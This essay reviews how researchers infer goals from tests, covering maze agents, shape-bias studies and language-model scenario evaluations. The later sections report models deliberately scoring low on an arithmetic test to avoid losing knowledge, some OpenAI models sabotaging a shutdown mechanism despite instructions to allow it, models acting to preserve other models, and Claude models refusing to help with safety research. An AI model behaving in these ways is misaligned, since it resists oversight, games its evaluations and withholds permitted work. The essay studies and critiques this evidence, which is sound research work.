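The size of a preference can also depend heavily on the test images. Ritter and colleagues tested one trained network on two sets of objects, and it chose the matching shape 68% of the time in one set and 97% in the other. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, reversed a well-known finding that image classifiers prefer texture to shape. They made the images and procedure more like tests given to children, and a wide range of networks then preferred shape. They used networks that others had already trained, so the reversal did not come from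 a change in training.

### Variation between variants and between seeds

Let *p*(*s*, *v*) be the probability that the agent from training seed *s* chooses the line in test variant *v*. The effect of changing the variant for one agent is *p*(*s*, *v*) − *p*(*s*, *v*′), and the effect of retraining with another seed and repeating the same test is *p*(*s*, *v*) − *p*(*s*′, *v*). These effects can be quite different in size, and the effect of retraining can depend on the variant.

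With a red line and a textured background, most of the 100 yellow-line agents made the same choice, which fits the report by Langosco and colleagues that their results held across seeds. The same agents disagreed sharply when the line was green. A researcher who repeated only the red-line test with more seeds would have become increasingly confident that the training procedure produces one kind of agent, when it produces several kinds that agree in that test.

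*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a speech-recognition study, found an even larger contrast. It compared six models that differed only in training seed. Their word error rates varied by 0.04 percentage points on new recordings of the kind used in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection, where the model that had scored best on the familiar kind scored worst. Ritter and colleagues likewise trained 15 networks that classified photographs almost equally well but differed considerably in how strongly they preferred shape. By contrast, Scimeca and colleagues found mostly small differences when they repeated their experiments with ten random starting points.

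Brown and Young argue that their many related training histories partly make up for having only one seed for each. That is reasonable for averages, since a preference that appears across dozens of agents is unlikely to come from one unusual seed. It is less convincing for comparisons between individual agents. The red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent were each trained only once, and another seed might have weakened or reversed the contrast between them.

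Brown and Young's finding of consistent rankings is still an important counterpoint to the idea that an agent's choices in new environments depend haphazardly on the test. It is also compatible with what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. An agent that prefers a green line to a yellow gem, and a yellow gem to a red line, has a consistent ranking. It seems to change its goal only if a researcher describes the first choice as "shape over colour" and the second as "colour over shape". Testing every pair reveals the ranking, so researchers don't have to choose between those descriptions. But it reveals the ranking only for the objects tested, and Brown and Young's test set included nothing yellow.

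## Cheese or corner: one maze agent described in several ways

In their other maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese at random spots instead, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

A second agent, trained with the cheese placed a little more freely, is harder to describe. Depending on the test mazes, its goal seems to be the corner, the cheese, one or the other in different circumstances, or something else.

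### Two agents and two training regions

In the first agent's training mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" always led to the same square. Langosco and colleagues then trained further agents with the cheese placed randomly in a square region at the top right, which ranged from 1 to 16 squares wide. Agents trained with wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer guarantees a reward when the region is wider.

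The second agent comes from this series. Its cheese lay somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied it in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They picked it because it looked interesting, and they cite its goal misgeneralization as one reason, so we can infer little from it about how common such agents are.

"Go to the corner" does not fully describe what this agent's training rewarded, because an agent that walked to the corner square and stopped there would usually have missed the cheese. An agent that followed either "go to the cheese" or "head for the top right, then go to any cheese nearby" would have earned nearly full reward. The mazes ranged from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. In the smallest, the 5 × 5 region covered the whole maze, so the agent had some practice at finding cheese anywhere, but only over short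 distances.

Mini and colleagues report that the agents trained with cheese in regions one and two squares wide did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares at all. "It ignores the cheese" is therefore a fair summary of the exact-corner agent, but not of the agent they studied.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the exact-corner experiment in a smaller maze, using the top-left corner, and showed the results without choosing among cheese positions. They fixed the walls and the starting square, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and coloured each square by how well the agent did when the cheese was there. Agents found the cheese over a larger area when more of their training levels had it away from the corner. However, each map covers only one wall layout and one training seed, so it doesn't show how the results vary with either.

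They also trained agents on a mixture of levels, some with the cheese exactly in the corner and the rest with it somewhere in a region around the corner. Under standard training, these agents scored low in unrestricted mazes however wide the region was. Widening the region did help in the series by Langosco and colleagues, where every training level used it. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires knowing the share of levels that use the region as well as its width.

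### What a sample of mazes shows

Mini and colleagues introduce their agent with four mazes. In two of them it passes up the cheese and goes to the top-right corner, and in the other two it goes to the cheese. Someone who had seen only one of these pairs would say either that the agent seeks the corner or that training had worked, depending on the pair.

To get a less selective picture, they drew 10,000 mazes at random and ran the agent once in each. They then kept only the mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner split. Without one, the cheese lies on the way to the corner and the agent doesn't have to choose. They say they also dropped mazes with the cheese inside the 5 × 5 region. This left 5,239 mazes, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

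So an agent chosen as an example of goal misgeneralization did what its designers wanted about two and a half times as often as it didn't, even in mazes where the two goals conflict. The filter is fair, but it has a large effect on the success rate, and other samples of mazes would also give honest measurements of the same policy. If the agent got the cheese in all the mazes that the filter removed, its success rate over the full 10,000 would be about 85%. A sample of large mazes with the cheese far from the corner would give a lower figure than 71.4%, because the agent goes for distant cheese less often.

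The filter also relies on the cheese and the corner being the only candidates. Some runs ended at neither. In one maze that Mini and colleagues illustrate, the agent stops short of the top right and settles towards the bottom right. The team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed runs like this as exceptions. They later called that a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals were richer than any combination of the two.

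Their statistics still record only whether the agent reached the cheese, so a run that ended in the corner counts the same as one that ended halfway down the right-hand side. The remaining 28.6% is therefore the rate at which the agent missed the cheese, not the rate at which it went to the corner, and a model that predicts these failures doesn't necessarily predict corner-seeking. Brown and Young's third category, for runs that reach neither object, would have separated the runs that ended elsewhere from those that ended in the corner.

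### Eleven measures of distance

The agent's choices follow a pattern. After watching videos of its runs, the team suspected that it was more likely to get the cheese when the cheese was close to the agent or to the top right. Two squares on either side of a wall may be many steps apart, so the team tried both straight-line distance and the number of steps along the path for five pairs of landmarks. They also tried an eleventh measure, the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the whole game grid.

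For each measure, the team fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and tested it on mazes left out of the fitting. Always guessing "reaches the cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. Six of the measures did better than this, at 73.2% to 77.5%, and the other five did slightly worse, at 70.8% to 71.3%. Four of those five measured the decision square's distance from the top right, which had been part of the team's original hunch.

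In a longer forum post on these statistics, signed "Peli", Peli Grietzer lists all eleven results, including the failures, so readers can easily see how much searching took place. Grietzer calls the analysis "extensive but non-rigorous" and reports that the team's statistical consultant knew of no rigorous method that would have been easy to apply.

The main difficulty is that the measures overlap. The straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When two measures are almost the same, a weight of −1 on the first gives nearly the same predictions as a weight of −2 on the first and +1 on the second, so a regression can hardly distinguish the two. The individual weights, and even their signs, may then mean very little.

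This happened when the team put all six successful measures into one regression. On its own, each measure had a negative weight, meaning that the agent was less likely to get the cheese when the distance was greater. In the combined regression, the number of steps from the cheese to the corner had a weight of +1.142, as if the agent preferred cheese that was a longer walk from the corner, while the straight-line distance between them had a weight of −2.522. An earlier analysis had included a measure with a puzzling positive weight among its four main findings. After a reader, Dan Braun, warned that the signs of correlated measures could mislead, the team re-examined that finding and dismissed it as an artefact.

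They chose the three measures whose regression coefficients kept the same sign across 2,000 random splits of the data. These three predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for all six.

| Measure | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the other two without it | Weight in 13 agents from different training regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | 75.9% | Negative in all 13 |
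| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% | 81.9% | Negative in all 13 |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 76.1% | 81.7% | Negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

Predictions with 82.4% accuracy make a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome. Predictions from the best single measure make about a fifth fewer. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to chance, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random and the team ran it only once per maze.

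The team's scoring method could also have produced part of the effect of step distance. Suppose an agent always chooses the cheese but has a 1% chance of going permanently astray at each step. It will reach cheese 10 steps away 90% of the time and cheese 50 steps away only 61% of the time, despite having the same preference in both cases. Peli acknowledges this problem and answers it well. The team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, then measured the probability of the first move towards the cheese. Lengthening the path reliably lowered that probability.

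Mini and colleagues take the predictability of the agent's choices as evidence that it pursues different goals in different contexts, but an agent with one fixed set of preferences would be predictable too. Peli sketches one that gets some reward on every turn for being near the top right and a fixed reward for reaching the cheese. It cares less about later rewards and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Like the real agent, it would prefer cheese that is a short walk away and cheese that is near the corner. The team doubted that such a model would match the data in detail, but thought it deserved "a fair shot".

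### The prediction about straight-line distance

The third measure in the table matters most for choosing between these descriptions. If an agent only discounts later rewards, its behavior should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not on how close it looks on the screen. If apparent closeness affects the agent's behavior even when the number of steps is the same, the simplest single-goal accounts fail.

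Alex Turner, who supervised the project, expected such an effect and proposed testing for it before the work began. His expectation came from shard theory, which holds that training gives a network several drives, each more active in situations like those where it led to reward. During training, the cheese the agent went for was usually close both visually and by path length, so a drive towards cheese might respond to both.

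In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, asked readers to forecast the team's findings before their release. The team had already finished its first round of experiments, and its members had recorded their own predictions, which Turner withheld until later. The questionnaire included ten statements about distance, all versions of the claim that the closer the landmarks are, the more likely the agent is to take the cheese. Turner also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

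One reader predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter but distance through the maze would not. This reader had talked to the team and warned that the forecast might not be entirely independent. Turner's hypothesis also predicted an effect of straight-line distance, so finding one could not distinguish it from the reader's forecast. The result for distance through the maze could distinguish them, and it contradicted the reader's forecast.

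The predicted effect appeared in the first batch of mazes. Straight-line distance to the cheese had a negative weight alongside step distance, and removing it lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%. The team then ran the agent in another 10,000 mazes. Peli reports that the other patterns reappeared, but removing straight-line distance did not lower accuracy at all. The post calls this the biggest source of doubt about the effect and describes the remaining evidence as weak.

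The later paper gives a more favourable impression. Mini and colleagues say that their conclusions held in a second set of 10,000 mazes, but don't mention that the measure was no longer needed there. They write in the main text that the agent's pursuit of the cheese is "perceptually activated" by visual closeness, but are more cautious in an appendix. They also describe the findings as mostly consistent across the agents from other training regions. That is generous for straight-line distance to the cheese, since three of the 13 weights are exactly zero, two more are smaller than 0.05, and one has the wrong sign.

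Predicting the effect in advance had some value, because it means nobody invented the hypothesis to explain the first batch of results. But the prediction gave only a direction. If the effect didn't exist, the weight would still come out negative roughly half the time, so getting the sign right favours a real effect by only about two to one. The prediction also didn't specify what would count as failure, so it succeeded if judged by the sign of the weight in the first batch but failed if judged by the loss of accuracy in the second.

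All 2,000 random splits reused the same 5,239 runs, so they are not separate confirmations, and any chance pattern in those runs would tend to appear in every split. The second batch replicated the result on different mazes, but with the same agent. The agents from other regions come closer to testing whether the effect is general, although each analysis used only about 550 mazes and there was only one agent per region.

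The effect may still exist. Removing step distance lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point in the first batch, yet the hand-edited mazes show that step distance matters. When two measures are so closely related, each can largely substitute for the other, so the accuracy lost by removing one is weak evidence about whether it matters. A better test would change how close the cheese looks while keeping the number of steps constant. The team tried some edits of this kind, but they were hard to make and the results were mixed.

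### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for a goal in the network itself. Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. The layer outputs 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids as they moved the cheese around, and found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's position. They describe these channels as internal representations of a goal.

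To test this, they ran the agent in one maze while replacing the numbers in the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should do nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes and redirect the agent when the cheese is in a different place. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and 11% when it was in the same place. The gap is much too large to be chance, but the 11% shows that the channels also carry some other information that affects the agent's choice.

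Picking channels by eye does limited harm here, because the researchers chose them for how they looked and then tested how they affected the agent's actions. They also compared them with 11 randomly chosen channels from the rest of the layer, measuring the average change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes. For the random channels, the change was 0.60% with the cheese in the same place and 0.54% with it in a random place, so its position made no real difference. For the hand-picked channels, the corresponding figures were 0.88% and 1.26%.

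That contrast is much less striking than 40% against 11%, even though both come from the same kind of intervention. The whole-maze average includes many squares where the agent has only one sensible way to go, whereas a change of target should matter most at decision squares. Both measures are reasonable, but each on its own would give a reader a very different idea of how much the channels control.

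These experiments rule out the explanation that the agent always heads for the corner and sometimes bumps into the cheese, because information about the cheese's location affects what the agent does even when the agent is far from it. It is less clear that the channels represent a goal. They may only encode where the cheese is, while another part of the network makes the agent approach it. A reader raised this objection soon after the team first published its results. Turner replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of mechanical parts like these, and that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the whole chain of computation that leads the agent to the cheese.

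The reply is reasonable as a point about language, but another experiment in the paper favours the objection. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activity in a maze with and without cheese and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese. If the vector represented how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should have had the opposite effect, but it changed nothing. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a general desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is. The researchers suggest that subtracting the vector mostly stops the network from seeing cheese at that spot, though in a few mazes the effect was not the same as hiding the cheese.

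Experiments that change the agent's internal activity also involve choosing test mazes and targets. Mini and colleagues could often send the agent to a place with no cheese by setting a single number in one channel to a high value. They tuned the size of the change on one maze, and their illustration shows three successes and one failure. Targets near the route to the top-right corner worked best. When they copied in activity from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway, much as it often ignores real cheese that is far from the top-right corner.

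They also tested every open square as a target, so they did not have to choose examples. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps along the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. With a score of 0.695, the agent has less than a 3% chance of walking straight to a target ten steps away. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either change, so the network must also use information about the cheese that the 11 channels don't carry.

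## Scenario tests of language models' goals

Researchers usually test a language model's goals by writing a scenario, often with simulated files, tools and colleagues, and recording what the model does in it. They then ask which goals the behaviour fits, as they do in maze tests, but written scenarios give them more freedom and more ways to make mistakes than mazes do.

Brown and Young could test every pair of their objects, but nobody can list every possible wording of a scenario, so researchers always have to select. Each unreported draft raises the chance of a false fit, as an unreported maze does. The wording can also suggest the behaviour that the test is meant to detect. For example, a note about how to avoid retraining might reveal what the experimenter hopes to see, in a way that cheese in a corner does not. A language model may also infer that it is being tested.

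The text also includes the user's instructions, which define the model's intended goal. If they are unclear, a model that misinterprets them can seem to be pursuing a goal of its own.

### A low score with two explanations

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while building more than 20 environments in which researchers can practise identifying a model's motives. One is a mathematics test based on earlier work by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The model reads that if it scores above 50% on arithmetic, its developers will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of the subject. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model that could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%. These results made it look as if the models were protecting themselves.

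R1's written reasoning suggested another explanation, that the model was confused about what the user wanted. It often quoted a sentence saying that the user wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, combined this with the 50% rule, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. The researchers then edited the scenario to make the user's wishes clearer. R1's rate fell to 6.5% with one set of edits and 4.2% with another, close to its rate when it had an incentive to do well. o3's rate fell from 31.6% to 0%. Kroiz and colleagues conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the low scores.

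They recommend five principles for designing such environments. The behaviour should have several plausible causes and should not be predictable from well-known habits of trained models. The instructions should have one clear meaning, nothing in the environment should nudge the model towards the behaviour, and the situation should be realistic.

These principles are hard to satisfy together. In a guessing game, some models looked up the answer in a file instead of guessing. This was surprising, but a real test probably wouldn't reveal where the answer was, so the models may have thought the file was part of the puzzle. In a more realistic scenario, a model editing a fundraising email discovers that the company's main client uses its product to track an ethnic minority. Nothing in the scenario suggests what the model should do, but if it tells the investors, its training in honesty is enough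 to explain why.

The researchers give another environment as an example of clear instructions. In it, a model finds a note in which an earlier copy of itself admits to tampering with a test and explains why it hid the tampering. By the researchers' own standard, this explanation nudges the model towards doing the same.

These environments, like the examples that Shah and colleagues built, can't show how often models misbehave. The researchers advise others to rework an environment if no model shows the behaviour of interest, and they focused on R1 because it underperformed far more often than other open models. Both choices are reasonable for practice material. They also say current models are generally not misaligned enough to behave in these ways consistently without some contrivance.

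### When an edit makes the behaviour disappear

Researchers can edit a scenario until a behaviour appears or disappears. If it disappears, the edit may have removed a confound (another cause of the behaviour), or it may have prevented a real motive from producing the behaviour.

Kroiz and colleagues changed several features at once. Both sets of edits deleted the misleading sentence and made the file longer. One also labeled the warning about high scores as for developers only. The other moved the warning to a list of past changes, with a note that the developers had hidden it from models but still applied the policy. A model that wanted to keep its knowledge of arithmetic might have overlooked the warning, or ignored it because of the label. Either way, its score would have risen even though its motive was unchanged.

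The table below compares the two explanations in four versions of the test.

| Version of the test | If the model does what the user seems to want | If the model protects its own abilities | Separates the explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording and warning | Low score | Low score | No |
| Original wording, but a high score leads to the removal of unrelated software | Low score | High score | Yes |
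| Clear request for a high score, warning as prominent as before | High score | Low score | Yes |
| Clear request for a high score, warning easy to miss | High score | High score | No |

The published edits fall somewhere between the last two versions, depending on how often the models noticed the warning. Researchers could estimate this by searching the models' reasoning for mentions of the warning, or by stopping some runs partway and asking the model what a high score would lead to. Only runs in which the model knew about the consequence and still scored high are evidence against a self-preservation goal.

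Changing one feature at a time would also help. If deleting the sentence alone brought R1's rate down to about 4%, with the warning still prominent, that would be strong evidence of confusion. If lengthening the file alone did so, the result would fit both explanations, because R1's misreading also depended on the 50% rule in that file.

The edited test must still be able to reveal the motive if it exists. One check is to replace the consequence with one the model reliably avoids elsewhere. If its score then falls, the model must be reading the warning and acting on it, so its indifference to losing arithmetic is evidence that it lacks the motive. Kroiz and colleagues similarly suggest varying the consequences to learn what a model values.

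The version with unrelated software should not replace that software with another AI model. Fortune (2026) describes University of California experiments in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers did not settle on a motive, suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". Either motive might lead a model to score low to spare another model, which would look the same as confusion about what the user wanted.

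### Why some models avoided shutdown

Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* (2025) describes tests in which models worked on simple mathematics problems until they received a warning that their computer would shut down. In the first experiments, o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

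The models that resisted shutdown might have had survival as a goal, or they might have learned in training to finish tasks whatever the obstacle. The priority of the instructions might also have been unclear to them, because allowing the shutdown meant leaving the problems unfinished.

Commenters raised this last possibility soon after the first results. Palisade Research responded by testing four clearer instructions, with 200 runs per experiment. The clearest gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47% of tests despite being told to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

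Kroiz and colleagues nevertheless attribute the behaviour to unclear instructions. They cite a further investigation in which the model stopped resisting shutdown once the instructions explicitly gave shutdown priority, even when it was told that it would be wiped and replaced.

These findings are compatible, because there are many ways to write clear instructions and each team tested only a few. Resistance continued under Palisade's clearest instruction, which suggests that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. Better instructions ended it in the other investigation, which is evidence against a strong desire to survive. Both results fit a trained habit of finishing tasks that only some wordings override, but they also fit a weak preference for survival.

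Palisade Research also tested for a survival motive. Telling models to allow "the machine" to be shut down, instead of "yourself", reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Warning a model that it would never run again substantially increased resistance in every model tested. This is evidence that completing the task was not the only motive, since the problems go unfinished whether or not the shutdown is permanent. But the warning also sounds like a line from a story about a rebellious machine, and Palisade thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional.

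A reader commenting on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the forum version of Palisade's post, suspected that the models were acting as if a hidden program would grade them, as in training. The reader therefore wrote instructions that gave a model points for shutting down once the message arrived. Under these instructions, adding a similar warning about never running again made no appreciable difference.

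The reader's conclusion that the models had no survival instinct is too strong, because a stronger motive could have outweighed a weak survival instinct. The reader had also repeatedly revised the instructions while testing them on two of the models, and warned that the results for those two were less reliable. Announcing the shutdown after the model had submitted its last answer would better separate a survival motive from the motive to finish the task, because the model would no longer need to keep running to finish it.

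OpenAI does not show users its models' full reasoning, so Palisade Research asked the models to explain what they had done. The models often wrote that they had needed to finish the task, but some misstated their instructions, so their explanations are weak evidence. The lack of visible reasoning also weakens the case that confusion caused o3's low score on the arithmetic test, because the evidence for it comes mainly from the edits.

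Palisade Research ran over a hundred experiments and released all the transcripts and code, so readers can see how much searching it did. Its confidence intervals don't correct for the number of comparisons, but chance cannot explain a rate as high as 47%. A bigger problem is that, according to a footnote, the team made several small changes to the set-up that increased resistance. The largest effect came from moving the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the developer's. This should have reduced resistance, because OpenAI trains its models to give developers priority, and Palisade could not explain the result. Readers therefore can't directly compare the rates under the clearer instructions with those from the first experiments.

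Palisade's experiments show that some models disable a shutdown mechanism despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. One of its researchers, replying to a comment on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, called a survival drive "merely one hypothesis" for this behavior and mostly not a good explanation. The Week's headline, *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*, uses that explanation, although the article quotes a later statement in which Palisade says that "robust explanations" are lacking.

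### Scenarios written by another model

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied their scenarios more systematically in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether four models acting as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. The scenarios differed in the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the research would change or monitor the tested model itself, and whether that model worked alone or with a user.

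Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research. The overall refusal rate was no different when the research concerned another model, but it varied greatly with the research's purpose. This is evidence that the models weren't refusing mainly to protect themselves from change, though Souly and colleagues note that a model might still see the other one as its replacement.

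Comparisons between the four models are less fair. Based on their experience with Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5, the researchers chose the safety-related purposes to produce unusual behaviour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, but the researchers had not chosen the purposes with those models in mind.

Another model, the evaluator, generated much of each scenario from a written description, playing the user and inventing the tools' output. The system was based on Petri, an open-source program for testing language models. The evaluator's original instructions were to find misalignment by getting the tested model to sabotage the task secretly. As a result, it sometimes made even ordinary research tasks provocative. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching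 advice, and the tested models sometimes refused the new task.

Souly and colleagues removed this instruction for some of the ordinary tasks, along with the descriptions of what misaligned behaviour would look like. Refusals then fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for Opus 4.5. What researchers tell the evaluator to look for can therefore affect the results, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

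The evaluator can also rewind a conversation and try another approach, and it often does so when the tested model refuses or mentions a test. Because of this automated retrying, the results depend on which attempts count. Suppose a model mentions a test in the first two attempts but not in the third. The rate of test mentions is 0% if only the last attempt counts, 100% if a mention in any attempt counts, and 67% if the researchers average over attempts. Souly and colleagues measure all three.

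### Models that suspect a test

Across the scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test. The models that mentioned a test didn't necessarily believe they were in one, and they often went on to treat the situation as real.

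A model's behaviour is harder to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. It may behave well because it shares its designers' goals or only to pass the test, and it may behave badly because it has a harmful goal or because it is treating the scenario as a game. Palisade Research cites an Anthropic report in which models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. But that comparison groups runs by what the models wrote, so some other difference between the runs could explain the result.

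Making the simulation more realistic solves only part of the problem. Souly and colleagues gave the models pairs of transcripts, one from ordinary programming work at the institute and one from similar tasks in their simulation. The best model identified the simulated one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. The researchers think this may be partly unavoidable. They tested models from 2025 and expected more capable ones to recognise tests more easily.

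Researchers can avoid invented scenarios by studying incidents from ordinary use. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) analysed more than 183,420 transcripts that people had shared on X and identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. However, users chose what to post, and researchers cannot rerun the conversations with one feature changed, so the incidents are better evidence that models behave this way than of why they do so.

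### When both beliefs and goals are unknown

A model's beliefs affect how its actions should be interpreted, even when it doesn't suspect a test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that you can often predict an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if you know the other two. People who study animals can usually assume basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. A low score on the arithmetic test fits a model that wants to please the user and believes the user wants a low score, but it also fits one that wants to keep its abilities and knows the user wants a high score.

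The text of a scenario can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. But when they gave Gemini fictional roles from a test of honesty, it almost always stopped role-playing on request. A researcher who counted every false statement in these experiments as a lie would fail to distinguish changed beliefs from role-playing.

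In another test, a model was classed as deceptive if it gave a wrong answer to a user with a harmful purpose. Gemma, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit this.

In a 2026 report on misconduct by several companies' models, Anthropic researchers assess a model's motives by considering what it seemed to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They treat the written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

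Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reach a goal square on a grid described in text. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstruction labelled about 70% of squares correctly.

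On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the model's failures came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. However, some of these matches would happen by chance. On an open grid, a move to the left is optimal whenever the goal is to the left, so about half of all possible goal positions would make it optimal. The 88.4% match rate on grids with few walls is well above half, but the 37.4% rate on the most maze-like grids is much weaker evidence.

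The same study included a distraction similar to the useless keys in Keys and Chests. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. The reconstructed grids had no category for keys, so they can't test this explanation or show whether collecting the key was a goal in itself or the model mistakenly treated the key as useful for another goal.

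It is also unclear whether the model used the picture that the researchers reconstructed. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when they altered every layer at once, and they leave open whether the picture caused the moves. This method would be even harder to apply to the arithmetic test. On a grid, researchers know where the goal is and can train and check the reconstruction against it. They have no comparable record of whether R1 believed that the user wanted a low score.

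## Test designs that limit the researcher's freedom

Small changes to a maze or scenario can reverse what an agent appears to pursue. Researchers who want to know how an agent behaves in general therefore have to treat the tested variants as a sample of all those someone could reasonably have built.

### Variants as a sample

Suppose an agent's fit rate, the share of episodes in which it does what a stated goal predicts, differs between variants with a standard deviation of σ. A researcher draws *V* variants at random and runs *m* episodes in each. The standard error of the average fit rate is

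√(σ²/*V* + *w*/(*Vm*)),

where *w* is the average variance of single episodes within a variant. Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. If σ is 0.2, four variants leave a standard error of at least 0.2/√4 = 0.1, however many episodes the researcher runs. With 100 variants, the floor falls to 0.02.

With 4,000 episodes and an average fit rate of 70%, the standard error is 0.100 if the episodes are spread over four variants, 0.021 if they are spread over 100, and 0.007 if every episode uses a new variant. A researcher who used four variants but analysed the 4,000 episodes as if they were independent would also report 0.007, which is about 14 times too small. When a program generates the levels, using a new level takes no more work than repeating an old one, so it is usually best to run one episode per level. Mini and colleagues tested their maze agent this way.

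Claims about a training procedure need a further term for training seeds. If the fit rate also has a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds, a test with 100 variants and eight seeds has a standard error of at least 0.07, nearly all of it from the seeds.

These formulas hold only for variants drawn at random. Hand-picked variants can be biased by any amount, and adding more of them doesn't help if the same person picks them for the same reasons.

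Psychologists discuss this problem as stimulus sampling. A researcher who shows 500 people one story about a lottery winner who keeps working learns a good deal about reactions to that story, but little about reactions to lottery winners who keep working in general, because the story is a sample of one. Researchers may also pick stories that suit their theory. *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier observation that researchers who think moral judgments are intuitive tend to use simple, emotional scenarios, while those who think such judgments rest on reasoning tend to use complicated ones that invite deliberation.

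### Fifteen teams and five hypotheses

Landy and colleagues measured how much the choice of materials alone can change a result. They took five hypotheses, each supported by one unpublished study. One was that people put less trust in negotiators who open with an extreme offer. Fifteen teams designed short online studies, with up to 13 teams working on each hypothesis. The teams received each hypothesis as a question that did not reveal the expected answer, and they didn't see one another's work. The blinding was incomplete, since four teams included someone who had designed one of the original studies.

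Including the original materials, there were 64 sets. In the first round, 7,500 people in the United States completed one randomly assigned set per hypothesis, so differences in results between the sets could not come from differences between the participants.

For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Effects ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations even for the hypothesis with the narrowest range. Chance accounted for between 1% and 24% of the variance in effects, depending on the hypothesis. For the hypothesis that people report their own automatic prejudices when asked, the average effect was 0.07, but the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.53 across sets of materials. If those effects are roughly normally distributed, only about 55% of sets would have a positive true effect.

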